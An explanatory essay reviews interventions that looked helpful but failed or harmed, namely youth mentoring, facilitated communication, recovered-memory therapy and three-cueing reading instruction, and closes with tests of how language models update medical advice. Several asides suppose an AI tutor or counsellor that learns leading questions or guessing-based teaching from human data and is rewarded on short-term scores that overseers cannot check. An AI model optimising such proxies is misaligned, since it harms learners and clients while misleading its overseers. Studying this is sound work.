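Debriefing takes about an hour, so perhaps nobody should expect much from it, but the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave boys more than five years of attention on average. Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded the study in 1935 after reading that 80% of the men who left a Massachusetts reformatory reoffended. He wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble and give them an adult friend. In the interview *When Helping Hurts*, Geoff Sayre-McCord, whose mother later ran the study, says Cabot was convinced that mentoring worked but lacked the evidence to support it.

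Cabot did, however, arrange a proper test. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes how his staff recruited 650 boys from poor districts of two factory cities near Boston. Teachers considered about half of them "difficult" and half "average". Psychologists rated every boy on 142 characteristics, including health, intelligence, temper and home life, and sorted the boys into 325 pairs as alike as possible. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair joined the programme. Criminologists now regard the study as the first randomized experiment in their field.

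The programme began in 1939, when the boys were between 5 and 13. McCord (1981) explains in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* that each boy in the treatment group had a counsellor who aimed to build a close relationship with him. The counsellors visited about twice a month, took the boys on trips and advised their families. More than half of these boys had tutoring, over 100 received medical or psychiatric care, and a quarter went to summer camp, according to a passage from McCord in Thingfinder's *Although the participants liked the program, its measured outcomes were negative* (2022). The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to reduce the programme in 1942. Whenever they dropped a boy, they also dropped his match, which left 253 pairs.

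The first results came in 1948, three years after the programme ended. Of the original 325 boys in each group, 96 from the programme and 92 from the other group had appeared in court. By 1956, among the 253 remaining pairs, 107 programme boys and 95 of their matches had been convicted of a serious crime. Neither difference was statistically significant. The programme had not prevented crime, but so far nobody had reason to think it had made things worse.

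### Worse results thirty years later

Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up as a graduate student, traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties. Her first search found records for 480 of the 506 men. *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978) reports that the men who had been through the programme generally believed it had helped them. *Is Counselling Useful?* (NZ Skeptics, 1995) puts the share who believed this at about two thirds.

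The comparison with their matches suggested the opposite. Men from the programme were significantly more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have high blood pressure or heart trouble, and to have died before 35. They had less prestigious jobs and found their work less satisfying. Among men with at least one conviction, those from the programme were more likely to have committed further crimes.

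As with debriefing, a man could remember the counsellor who had taken him on trips and helped him with arithmetic, but he had never experienced growing up without one. His opinion of the programme was probably an honest report of how the counsellor had treated him. The only way to estimate what difference the counsellor had made was to compare the man's life with his match's, and the two men would have had no reason to do that.

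McCord considered several explanations. She found some support in the data for one, that the programme had raised expectations that later life did not meet. She later favoured another, that boys had learned bad behaviour from each other at summer camp. The camps gave them a lot of unsupervised time together, and much of the harm seemed to be among the boys who had attended.

The camp theory is plausible, but the random assignment does not support it, because the coin toss decided only which boys joined the programme. Counsellors chose which of those boys went to camp. If a counsellor sent the boys who worried him most, those boys would have done worse than their matches anyway. The pairs were alike at the start of the study, but the matching could not account for trouble that began later. McCord's colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

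### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Critics have also questioned the main result. McCord's 1978 analysis did not compare the men pair by pair, so when one man was missing, his match stayed in the figures and the groups were no longer perfectly balanced. She repeated the analysis in 1981 with 241 complete pairs and again reported harm. The programme boys may also have started slightly behind. On 19 of 20 characteristics, small differences favoured the boys outside the programme. Many of these characteristics are correlated, so a little bad luck in the coin tosses could have produced the whole pattern.

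The result on repeat offending has its own flaw, because it covers only men with at least one conviction. Suppose the programme had kept some boys from committing what would have been their only offence, a minor one, but had no effect on the most troubled boys. Those it helped would drop out of the comparison, and a larger share of the remaining offenders would be repeat offenders. The programme would look harmful even though it had reduced crime. The 1956 counts do not suggest that this happened, since slightly more programme boys had convictions, but the measure is a weak basis for claiming harm.

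The finding on early death has not held up well. Welsh and colleagues searched death records up to 2017, by which time 446 of the men had died. They found no significant difference in the men's age or cause of death, or in the number who died before 40. Harm that faded with age cannot explain why the difference in early deaths disappeared, because all the men had died or turned 40 before McCord finished her follow-up. More likely, the original result rested on a small number of deaths and depended on setting the age cutoff at 35.

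The illnesses, drinking and poor jobs remain as evidence of harm, but they are not independent, because a man who drinks heavily is more likely to fall ill and to lose a good job. There is strong evidence that the programme failed to prevent crime and weaker evidence that it damaged the boys, though the weaker evidence is enough to rule out the large benefits that Cabot expected and that many of the men believed they had received. An overseer deciding whether to approve more such programmes could have learned of the failure from the court records in 1948, three decades before anyone reported harm.

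## Facilitated communication and recovered-memory therapy

It takes years to learn how mentoring affects a boy's adult life, but some practices depend on a claim that researchers can check quickly. In facilitated communication, a helper assists a nonspeaking disabled person with typing messages. Short experiments showed that the helpers were writing the messages themselves. Recovered-memory therapy tries to bring back forgotten memories of childhood abuse. In experiments lasting a few weeks, psychologists used some of the same techniques to give people memories of events that had probably never happened.

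### A hand on the keyboard

Rosemary Crossley first used facilitated communication in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s, with teenagers who had cerebral palsy, a condition that impairs control of movement. A helper, called a facilitator, steadies the person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while they point to letters or type. *Perspective: Presuming Autistic Communication Competence*, a sympathetic account, explains that the original aim was to withdraw this support as the person became more skilled.

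By the early 1990s the method had reached the United States, where helpers used it with severely autistic people. The helpers believed these clients had normal intelligence but couldn't control their bodies well enough to show it. The idea is not absurd, since someone with cerebral palsy may understand speech perfectly well but be unable to produce it. The typed messages had serious consequences. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes a girl with cerebral palsy and a diagnosis of severe intellectual disability whose messages contained a request to leave her institution and go to school, which a court allowed. Other clients' messages contained accusations of sexual abuse.

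### Showing the helper a different picture

A researcher can use a message-passing test to find out who is choosing the letters, by giving the client information that the helper does not have. Suppose the client sees a picture of a cup while the helper, behind a screen, sees a key. If the client's hand types "cup", the client is writing, but if it types "key", the helper is. If it types nothing, the result is unclear, because the client may be tired or anxious.

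Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published one of the first American tests of facilitated communication in 1993. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, describes the test. Staff at a centre for disabled people in Schenectady, New York, had taken up the method in 1991 and wanted to prove that it worked. They chose 12 autistic clients who could reliably type at least single words with help, nine of whom regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The nine helpers, who believed firmly in the method, told the clients that the purpose was to show others that the words were the clients' own, and all 12 typed their agreement.

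Clients tried to name pictures of everyday objects. In some trials, only the client saw a picture, and typed either with the helper's physical support or with spoken encouragement alone. In others, the client and helper saw either the same picture or different ones. Judges who did not know the method scored the answers. In 180 trials, no client clearly named a picture that the helper had not seen.

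Defenders of facilitated communication object that autistic people have trouble finding words under pressure. The staff had tried to allow for this by letting clients get used to the room, keeping sessions short and giving breaks. The clients also typed plenty of answers, of which some were gibberish, some were real words unrelated to the pictures, and some described the picture the helper had seen. Anxiety might stop a client from naming a picture, but it cannot explain how the client described one that only the helper had seen.

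Twelve clients at one centre are a small sample, but KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism* reports that within a few years dozens of experiments had shown that the helpers were doing the spelling. A review published in 2018 found no evidence that clients could identify words or objects without their helpers.

### How helpers write without knowing it

The Schenectady results devastated the helpers, who seem to have had no idea that they were controlling the typing. People often make small movements, without noticing, toward something they are thinking about, which is also how Ouija boards work. A helper who has just watched a client type "I want to go h" expects an "o". Slight pressure toward the "o" is enough to move the hand the helper is holding, and the helper feels it move and thinks the client moved it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that believing in the method makes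 this more likely.

Experience does not correct helpers' mistaken belief that the client is writing the messages. The messages make sense and fit what the helper knows about the client, so each session looks like another success. Wheeler and colleagues warned that helpers were unlikely to discover the problem from anything typed by this method. An AI trained on the typed conversations would be unlikely to discover it either. It would learn to treat the messages as the client's own wishes, including requests to change medication or move house, and an experienced helper overseeing it would approve.

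### The letterboard revival

In 2001 Soma Mukhopadhyay, the mother of an autistic boy, brought the Rapid Prompting Method from India to the United States. Elizabeth Vosseller, an American speech pathologist, later launched a nearly identical method called Spelling to Communicate. In both, the client points to letters on a board that the helper holds. Unlike in facilitated communication, the helper does not touch the client, but can still influence the answer by shifting the board, giving spoken prompts or reacting as the finger nears a letter.

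A message-passing test would work just as well here, but KFF Health News reports that both founders have declined to have their methods tested this way. Elizabeth Bonker, who communicates on a keyboard that her mother holds, said that calls for such tests are disrespectful to disabled people. Her reaction is understandable for anyone who has had to prove their intelligence to strangers. But if the words aren't the client's, the helper is making choices in the client's name, which is worse than the discomfort of a half-hour picture test.

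A popular podcast, *The Telepathy Tapes*, came close to repeating the Schenectady researchers' test by accident. The host showed things to helpers and clients, and the clients, with their helpers present, typed what the helpers had seen. The podcast presented this as telepathy. The Schenectady researchers had seen the same pattern and concluded that the helpers were producing the messages.

Leading American organisations for autism science, psychology and speech pathology reject these methods, according to KFF Health News. Federal advisers have become more receptive to them. Mother Jones' *RFK’s Overhauled Autism Committee Is Even Worse Than It Looks* (2026) found that several new members of the government's autism committee had ties to organisations promoting spelling. In April 2026 the committee used Bonker's wording in a resolution that called "robust" communication programmes essential.

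The best argument for the methods is that a few people who learned this way now type alone. Vikram Jaswal, a University of Virginia psychologist who works with letterboard users, has met a couple of hundred of them and says only a handful can type independently. Those few deserve to be taken at their word, and they are a good reason not to assume that a person who cannot speak has nothing to say. But their ability to type alone does not show who is writing the messages of users who still need assistance.

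Supporters also point to writing style. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* compared texts written with physical support and found traces of both the client's style and the helper's. This is evidence against the view that the client contributes nothing, but, as the paper acknowledges, it can't show who supplied the content. A helper might also write differently for different clients without meaning to. Other researchers have used motion sensors to study who moves first. Even a movement that starts in the client's hand could be a response to a cue from the helper, so these recordings cannot replace a test of what the client knows.

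Speech specialists accept other methods in which nonspeaking people select pictures or letters without a helper's influence. Amy Lutz, a historian whose adult son is profoundly autistic, told KFF Health News that people in spelling programmes miss out on evidence-based education.

### Therapy to recover memories

Helpers' messages led to many false accusations of sexual abuse, some against fathers who doubted the method. In the same years, other families faced accusations that began in psychotherapy. Recovered-memory therapists believed that the mind can repress the memory of a traumatic experience, or push it out of consciousness, and that the repressed memory continues to damage the person's health. They thought clients had to recall the memory to heal.

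*False memories in forensic psychology* lists the techniques therapists used to try to recover memories of abuse. They asked clients directly about abuse, searched for things that might trigger a memory, hypnotised clients and led them through guided imagery, in which the client pictures a scene that might have happened. Some explored past lives. Therapists repeated these sessions for weeks or years until a memory appeared.

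A recovered-memory therapist has little chance of finding out that a client was never abused. When a client remembers nothing, the therapist assumes the memory is repressed and keeps looking, and any memory that eventually emerges seems to show that the therapy worked. Experimental psychologists objected that the techniques were highly suggestive, and set out to test whether suggestion could create an entire false memory.

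### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, gave 24 adults four short stories about their own childhoods. An older relative had supplied three of them, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant, aged about five, got lost in a shopping mall, cried, and was found by an elderly woman. The relative had confirmed that nothing of the kind had happened. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each story and then discussed it in two interviews over the following weeks. By the end, six of the 24 (25%) seemed to remember all or part of the invented event. Loftus and Pickrell called this an "existence proof" and did not claim to know how common such memories were.

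In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people and published their scoring rules in advance. Their interviewers encouraged participants to keep trying, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". Coders found a false memory in 15% of participants at the written stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. Most of these memories were partial, and participants rated their clarity at 3.2 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for real memories. When the researchers revealed that one story was invented, 85% of all participants correctly identified it.

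Getting lost is common, so some participants may have been remembering something real. The researchers excluded 63 people, about a third of those who started, because their relatives thought they might have been lost as children. But some of the remaining relatives had probably forgotten an incident.

Rarer events make this explanation less likely. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited childhood photographs to show 20 students in a hot-air balloon. After three interviews, ten had a full or partial memory of the ride. Another experiment tested guided imagery, one of the therapists' own techniques. Researchers told 65 students that they had once spilled a punch bowl at a wedding. According to *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review by Brewin and Andrews, 36% of those who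 went through guided imagery developed some false memory of the event, compared with 12% of those who only thought about it.

### The dispute over scoring

Andrews and Brewin rescored transcripts shared by Murphy and colleagues in *Lost in the Mall?*. They looked for six details of the invented story, such as crying and being helped by an elderly woman. People with a supposed false memory recalled fewer than two on average. Of those with a partial memory, 58% did not recall being lost. About half of the false memories included experiences that might have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. When Andrews and Brewin excluded those cases and required the main details, the false-memory rate was 4%.

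The same 123 people therefore give very different results:

| Standard | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Participants said they remembered the event or believed it had happened | 66% |
| Coders found a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Participants said they remembered the event | 14% |
| Coders found a full memory | 8% |
| Andrews and Brewin's rules | 4% |

Loftus and her colleagues reply in *Still Lost in the Mall* that real memories also mix facts, guesses and pieces of other events, so a false memory built partly from real experience is still false. Murphy and Greene add that some of the six details were poor choices: for instance, none of the participants with a full memory mentioned their age. Both replies are reasonable, and 4% is probably too low. But 35% includes many people who would not have said they remembered anything. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave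 the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point out that agreement between coders was modest, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) as low as 0.60 for Murphy's team and 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin.

I give most weight to the participants' own answers, since people act on what they believe. That makes 14% the best single figure for false memories, though it may be a little high because some participants could have been recalling real incidents they had forgotten. The 52% who believed the story without remembering it also matter, because a client could cut off a parent over a belief alone.

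### From a shopping mall to abuse

Szojka and colleagues argue that we can infer little about accusations of abuse from these experiments. The researchers told participants that a trusted relative had supplied the story, and participants had nothing to lose by accepting it. Abuse is also much harder to imagine than getting lost. In one experiment, researchers suggested to 20 people that they had once been lost in a mall and had once received an enema. Three formed false memories of being lost and none of the enema. That difference could easily be chance, but a larger experiment with religious events also found fewer false memories of the implausible event (6%) than of the plausible one (22%).

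On the other side, Loftus and her colleagues argue that real cases can involve stronger suggestion than any laboratory study. This seems right for recovered-memory therapy, where a client might spend a year with a trusted professional who expects to find abuse. Several of Szojka's points carry less weight for an adult client because they concern children, who are often reluctant to report real abuse. Researchers cannot ethically settle the matter by trying to plant memories of abuse.

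Many clinicians believe that some clients recover true memories of abuse. Drouin and colleagues report that most memory researchers doubt that repression happens often, but a true memory can return without it. People forget painful events for ordinary reasons, or avoid thinking about them for years, until something reminds them, so a therapist who dismissed every recovered memory would fail people who really had been abused. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* treats recovered memories as a kind of involuntary memory, which comes to mind without effort. It describes suggestion by another person as the typical source of wholly false memories. A memory that returns unprompted therefore deserves more trust than one that first appears after months of hypnosis.

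A person's account of a memory is a poor guide to whether the memory is true. Murphy and colleagues showed interview extracts about the invented event to 1,006 mock jurors. The jurors believed the event had happened 70% of the time when coders had found a full memory, and 56% of the time when coders had found none. Unlike real jurors, they heard no cross-examination, and they had not been warned that any of the stories might be false. But an overseer who relied on a transcript to approve an AI therapist's questions would have much the same information as the mock jurors. Repeated questioning also raised the share of true events that interviewees recalled from 75% to 87%, so a therapist who had seen it help with real memories would have some reason to trust it.

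### What a short test can refute

Facilitated communication works only if the client chooses the letters. The picture test showed that the helpers chose them, so there was no need to follow clients for years to see whether they benefited from expressing themselves. A good result on a short test is much less conclusive than this failure was. The heart-rhythm drugs suppressed extra beats, which was what their short test measured, but they still killed patients.

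The memory experiments refute a narrower claim, that clients come to remember only things that happened. This is enough reason to stop using hypnosis and guided imagery to search for abuse. But the experiments cannot show whether a particular client's memory is false, or how often therapists have created false memories. They also cannot show whether a therapy leaves people better off years later. Researchers need randomized trials with long follow-up to learn that, like the one that eventually raised the possibility of harm from mentoring.

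A developer could use the same kind of experiment to test an AI counsellor before it saw any clients. After relatives had described the volunteers' childhoods, some volunteers could discuss an invented event with the AI and others could discuss it with a neutral interviewer. Researchers could then compare how many in each group came to remember the event. The test would take weeks, and would detect whether the AI had learned to ask leading questions from therapists who didn't know they were asking them.

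## Teaching children to read by guessing from context

A child reading aloud can seem to read a word that they have guessed from a picture and a familiar sentence pattern, much as the typing in facilitated communication looked fluent even though the helper was choosing the letters. Many teachers have encouraged this guessing through three-cueing, a method in which a child works out an unknown word from the meaning of the sentence, its grammar and usually the word's first letter. Experiments since the 1970s have found that weak readers rely on context more than strong readers do. Children in Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme that critics link to three-cueing, made large gains within months, but in third and fourth grade they scored below similar children who had not taken part.

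### Three cues for one word

APM Reports' *At a Loss for Words* traces the theory to Ken Goodman, an American education professor who presented it at a conference in 1967. Goodman thought readers identify each word by predicting it and using just enough information to check the prediction, rather than by looking closely at its letters.

Suppose a beginner is reading "John rubs his bike" and does not know the second word. Reading Rockets, a website for teachers, works through a similar sentence. The child would use the cues like this:

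1. Meaning: John could ride, wash, push or sell a bike.
2. Grammar: the word must be a verb that fits after "John", such as "rides" or "washes".
3. Letters: the word starts with "r", so it is probably "rides".

"Rides" makes sense, fits the grammar and ends in the right letter, but the word is "rubs". A child who has learned phonics, the links between letters and sounds, would say the sounds r-u-b-s and blend them. This is slower at first, but it uses every letter and helps the child read "rub" and "tub" later. Timothy Shanahan (2026) explains in *How Can Effective Teaching Do Harm?* that phonics draws children's attention to spelling patterns, which makes words easier to remember.

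Marie Clay, a developmental psychologist at the University of Auckland, created Reading Recovery in the 1970s and 1980s. The Reading Recovery Council of North America, which promotes the programme, maintains that she and Goodman began their research at the same time without knowing of each other's work. It also objects to the word "guessing", pointing out that Goodman described a ten-step process and that people have wrongly applied the word to Clay. A child who uses three cues is not guessing at random, but careful reasoning from the wrong information still produces wrong words such as "rides". Lessons can also be much cruder than the theory. APM Reports recorded a teacher introducing "Picture Power" to a class, and a mother recalling that she heard a teacher tell a kindergarten class to look at the first letter and decide whether the word was "fox" or "bear".

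### Who relies on context

Goodman's theory had some evidence behind it. Reading Rockets acknowledges many studies in which children's mistakes follow the cues it describes. A child who reads "pony" for "horse" is thinking about meaning. But mistakes show what readers do when they fail to recognise a word, which may differ from how they recognise other words.

Goodman also ran an experiment in 1965 in which children read a list of words and then a story containing them. In the story, they correctly read most of the words they had missed on the list. Context may have helped, but the children were also seeing the words for the second time. Tom Nicholson, a New Zealand researcher, repeated the experiment in 1991 with the story first. Poor readers still did better with the story, but the older, better readers gained little or nothing from it.

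The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had found a similar pattern in the late 1970s by timing how fast people read a word aloud after an unfinished sentence. Weak readers sped up more than strong readers when the sentence fitted the word, and slowed down more when it did not. Strong readers recognise most words so quickly that context has little time to help. The Colorado Department of Education's *Assessing, Preventing and Overcoming Reading Disabilities Course* likewise teaches that skilled readers can read lists of words without context, and that poor readers use context because they know fewer words.

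Three-cueing therefore trains beginners in a habit of weak readers. That is a good reason to doubt the method, but we cannot tell from experiments on how people read which teaching works best. For example, strong readers do not sound out every word, but learning to sound out words may still be the best way to become a strong reader.

### How much phonics helps

In 2000 the National Reading Panel, set up by the US government at the request of Congress, combined 38 studies of systematic phonics (phonics taught in a planned order). It found an average effect of 0.41 standard deviations, which would put the average child taught this way ahead of about 66% of the comparison children. The effect was about 0.55 when teaching started by first grade and 0.27 when it started later.

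Gregory Camilli and his colleagues re-analysed the panel's studies and found smaller effects. The panel had grouped comparison classes that received some phonics with those that received none. After allowing for this, and for differences such as one-to-one tutoring, Camilli's team estimated in 2003 that systematic phonics had an advantage of 0.24 over less systematic phonics. In a further analysis in 2006, the estimate fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

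The smaller figures weaken the claim that a strict phonics programme will transform children's reading. They give little support to three-cueing, because many of the comparison classes learned some phonics too. None of these figures separates the effect of three-cueing from the effects of the other things teachers did. Shanahan adds that phonics can also go wrong, because children who expect English spelling to be completely regular do less well than children who learn that it is complicated.

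### Why guessing looked like reading

Beginners often read predictable books, with a repeated sentence and a picture on each page: "I see a cat. I see a dog. I see a duck." After the first page, a child needs only the picture to read the sentence. The teacher hears every word read correctly, whether or not the child has looked at the letters.

*Concerns Raised Over Reading Recovery's Long-Term Effects* (Sparks, 2022) describes how Reading Recovery teachers, who listen more carefully than most, keep a "running record" in each lesson of the words the child misread and the possible reasons. But a correct guess would not appear in this record. To find out whether the child had read the word, the teacher could cover the picture or write the word on a card, much as the researchers in Schenectady tested facilitated communication by hiding the picture from the helper. An AI trained on transcripts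 of ordinary lessons would be given the same correct answers the teacher hears, with no such test to check them against.

The habit fails when books have fewer pictures and less predictable words. In a comment on Shanahan's article, one teacher describes a boy who had Reading Recovery in first grade. In the later years of primary school, he still did not know all the letter sounds and could not read even simple three-letter words unless he had memorised them. The teacher suspects that he had learned to cope well enough to hide the problem from earlier teachers. This is one anecdote, but it suggests how early success could delay the help a child needs.

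### The Reading Recovery trial

Reading Recovery gives the weakest readers in first grade, aged six or seven, a daily half-hour one-to-one lesson with a specially trained teacher for 12 to 20 weeks. According to What Works Clearinghouse's *Reading Recovery* (2023), a US government review, teachers fit the lessons to each child and may include phonics, vocabulary and writing. The programme contains much more than three-cueing, so its results don't isolate the effect of that method.

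*Reading Recovery* (May, Sirinides and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial with 6,888 children in more than 1,200 American schools. In each school, the researchers paired children with similar scores and randomly chose one of each pair to start the programme. The others had normal lessons and any extra help their school usually gave. More than three quarters of them got extra teaching, typically in small groups.

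The researchers tested the children when the lessons ended, around the middle of first grade. What Works Clearinghouse puts the effect at 0.46 standard deviations on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, enough to move an average comparison child from the 50th percentile to the 68th. The effect was 0.93 on the Observation Survey, which Clay designed and the programme uses. The larger figure may partly reflect practice in what that survey measures, but 0.46 on an independent test is still impressive.

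The programme's supporters think the government review understates this result. The review rates the evidence as "moderate" because it counts the trial as a single study. Robert Schwartz (2023), a former president of the Reading Recovery Council, argues that the trial was really four studies, since each year brought new schools, teachers and children. He has a point, though few critics doubt the early gains. Whether those gains last is a harder question, and the trial could not settle it because, as Englert explains, the comparison children got Reading Recovery in the second half of the year, so there was no untreated group to follow.

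### Children on either side of the cut-off

To measure later effects, the researchers used the way schools chose children. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, which funds US education research, teachers gave children the Observation Survey, ranked them by score and gave the available places to the lowest scorers. In a school with eight places, the eighth-lowest scorer would get one and the ninth-lowest would not, though the two might read almost equally well.

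Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. In its simplest form, they fit the equation

later score = a + b × (entry score − cut-off) + τ × R

where R is 1 for children in the programme and 0 for the others. The term with b allows for the fact that children who start ahead tend to stay ahead. The number τ is the jump at the cut-off. If the programme has no lasting effect, children just below and just above the line should do about equally well later, and τ should be close to zero.

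May, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade*, obtained state test scores for 9,879 third-graders and 6,345 fourth-graders. Children who had been in Reading Recovery scored 0.19 to 0.43 standard deviations below similar children who had not, or about half a grade to a full grade behind. Together with earlier results from the 2016 report, the cut-off comparisons look like this:

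| When | Test | Reading Recovery children |
|---|---|---|
| End of the lessons | Observation Survey | 0.68 higher |
| End of first grade, about five months later | Observation Survey | 0.30 higher |
| Third and fourth grade | State reading tests | 0.19–0.43 lower |

The first two rows cover only children who were in first grade in 2011–12, while the last row also covers several later years and uses different tests, so the table does not follow one group of children over time. Still, more than half the advantage on the same test disappeared within five months. The 2016 report also included an early estimate for third grade that was not statistically significant, and warned that the data were far too sparse for a firm conclusion.

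### Missing children and other objections

Sparks reports that the researchers could follow fewer than a quarter of the children into third grade and only 15% into fourth. This could make a benefit look like a loss if different kinds of children went missing on each side of the cut-off, whereas random losses would only make the estimate less precise. For example, if the weakest readers in the comparison group had changed schools most often, those who remained would have been unusually good readers, and Reading Recovery would have looked harmful. The researchers checked for such differences and found none. Shanahan finds their checks convincing, but the checks could cover only what the researchers had measured.

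What Works Clearinghouse rejected the follow-up for a different reason, finding that the researchers had analysed a score other than the one schools used to assign places. If so, a teacher might have given a place to a child who seemed to be struggling in ways the analysed score missed, and the equation could not correct for that. The reviewers then treated the study as an ordinary comparison of two groups and found inconclusive evidence that the groups were alike at the start. Their report lists the 2022 conference version but links to the journal article. Shanahan relies on the journal article and could not find a separate review of it.

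This objection is serious, but the early results answer part of it. May and Blakeney (2022), in *Replication of Short-Term Experimental Impacts of Reading Recovery's Investing in Innovation Fund*, tested whether the cut-off method could reproduce the randomized trial's first-grade findings, and concluded that the method was valid. A hidden weakness among the Reading Recovery children would normally have lowered their first-grade scores too, so this test could have missed it only if it mattered more in later grades, as a limited vocabulary might.

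In *Revisiting the Recently Reported Longitudinal Study of Reading Recovery*, the Reading Recovery Council objects that the comparison children were better readers to begin with. The study was designed to adjust for this difference, so the objection holds only if the adjustment used the wrong score. The Council also objects that the study ignored the teaching children received after first grade. Others, commenting on Shanahan's article, object that the study counted a child who had one week of lessons the same as a child who had twenty. Shanahan defends this rule, which resembles the one in the hormone trials. He has complained for decades that Reading Recovery improves its own figures by excluding children who leave without making enough progress.

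The Council's best counter-evidence is a British study that followed children to age 16. What Works Clearinghouse gives average exam scores of 42.5 for Reading Recovery children and 32.0 for children at schools without the programme, a large and statistically significant difference. But other children at the Reading Recovery schools averaged 40.2, and the difference between them and the Reading Recovery children could easily be chance. The schools may have differed in other ways, or the programme may have helped their other pupils too. The study had only 271 pupils and no random assignment, so it cannot outweigh the American one, but it is a reason to be cautious about claiming lasting harm.

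There is fairly strong evidence that Reading Recovery's early advantage does not last, and weaker evidence that the programme leaves children worse off. Shanahan would still stop using it until someone explains the result. He argues that, as in medicine, withdrawing a treatment should require less evidence than introducing one. Sparks reports that the programme costs about $5,400 to more than $10,000 per child, which strengthens Shanahan's case.

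### How a gain might become a loss

One explanation, from critics of three-cueing, is that the lessons teach a bad habit. Shanahan doubts that most children follow such advice closely enough for it to matter, but he accepts that daily one-to-one lessons might be more persuasive. He thinks it more likely that the children chosen for the programme had lasting difficulties that the entry test did not detect, in which case the programme neither harmed them nor solved their problems. He also suggests that children who still struggle after so much help conclude that they are stupid.

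Henry May, who led the research, has suggested that the lessons may improve early skills that matter less for understanding harder texts. He also thinks schools may withdraw support from children who appear to have caught up. The Council's *Response To Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery Through Third and Fourth Grade* similarly argues that children need good classroom teaching afterwards to benefit fully from the programme. Shanahan's account of the follow-up counts against a simple version of this explanation, because the children later needed at least as much extra help as the comparison children did, though they may still not have received enough. May told K-12 Dive that he was not sure whether to blame the programme or the support schools gave afterwards.

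### Changes in schools and laws

Education Week (2019) surveyed teachers of early readers in the United States and found that 75% still taught three-cueing, and more than a quarter told beginners to look at the pictures first. An AI that imitated those teachers would have done the same. In the autumn of 2025, the Fordham Institute and RAND surveyed more than 1,200 teachers of children up to third grade. About a third mixed phonics with cueing, according to Education Week (2026), although most favoured phonics. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them cannot give an exact rate of decline.

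Publishers and colleges have changed too. Lucy Calkins, whose reading curriculum was among the most popular in American primary schools, revised it in 2022 to include much more phonics. According to Education Week, a 2026 review by the National Council on Teacher Quality found that about one in five teacher-training programmes still used some outdated practices. The National Education Policy Center's *Report on Reading Instruction Falls Far Short of the Standards It Promotes* (2026) summarises Elena Aydarova's critique of that review. She found the review's methods flawed and several of its claims unsupported.

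By the end of 2024 at least 11 states had banned or restricted three-cueing, according to KCUR (2025). Missouri joined them in 2025, and the Bush Institute's *Monthly Education Update* (2026) reports that Oklahoma has prohibited training teachers in it. The Missouri bill, as quoted by Education Week (2025), sensibly allowed teachers to use pictures and context to help children understand a text, but not to teach them to read words.

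Federal legislation has moved more slowly. In July a U.S. Senate committee approved the *READ Act* (2026), which defines three-cueing as teaching that relies on context, pictures or grammar as the "primary basis" for recognising words. This definition might not cover teachers who mix three-cueing with phonics. In September the House passed a bill to favour the "science of reading" in some federal grants (Sarah Schwartz, *Federal 'Science of Reading' Legislation Passes the House*, 2026). Shanahan supports teaching phonics but argues in *Why Congress's Latest Foray Into the Reading Wars Is Too Sloppy* that the House bill is too sloppy to work.

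### When to test the child

May still calls Reading Recovery perhaps "the most effective intervention if you want to produce benefits in 1st grade". Rewarding an AI tutor for reading scores after twenty weeks would have strongly reinforced Reading Recovery teachers' methods. Rewarding it for scores at the end of first grade would have reinforced them less strongly. If the follow-up is right, rewarding it for third-grade scores would have discouraged them. Those scores would also have come two years late, and would never have been available for most of the children in this study. Choosing when to measure is one of several problems with training AI tutors on learning results.

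In 2016, an overseer who approves lessons in advance could reasonably have approved Reading Recovery, because the largest trial available showed an excellent result. But the overseer could have asked for third-grade scores before treating the gains as permanent. The decision about prompts to guess words from pictures was simpler. By about 1980, Stanovich and West's experiments had given overseers reason to stop approving those prompts, decades before anyone had the third-grade scores.

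## What language models have inherited from medical and therapeutic practice

General-purpose language models learn from much more varied text than the records of one group of teachers or doctors. That text includes decades of medical journals and guidelines, with both abandoned advice and the advice that replaced it. Researchers have tested how often models repeat the abandoned advice. Recent models usually give the current advice but often omit some of the details. Some models from 2023 and 2024 still adjusted estimates of kidney function for race, although a 2021 formula had dropped the adjustment. Nearly all of these tests cover errors that experts have already recognised.

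### Updating advice from a new guideline

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and collected 1,709 changes in recommendations. In their test, ChronoEvo, they gave each of 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. The test therefore measures how well a model uses new guidance rather than its recall.

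Another model, GPT-5, graded each answer on three yes-or-no questions:

1. Recognition: does the answer reflect the general direction of the change?
2. Clinical correctness: is the answer consistent with the new recommendation?
3. Full incorporation: does the answer include every clinically important part of the change, such as the dose, the strength of the advice and who should receive the treatment?

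Suppose the old advice was to keep peanuts from high-risk babies until age three, and the new advice is to start at four to six months, with an allergy test first for babies with severe eczema. An answer that recommends peanuts from four months but leaves out the test incorporates only part of the change. The grader would also have to decide whether the omission made the answer clinically wrong.

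These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (Google, medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
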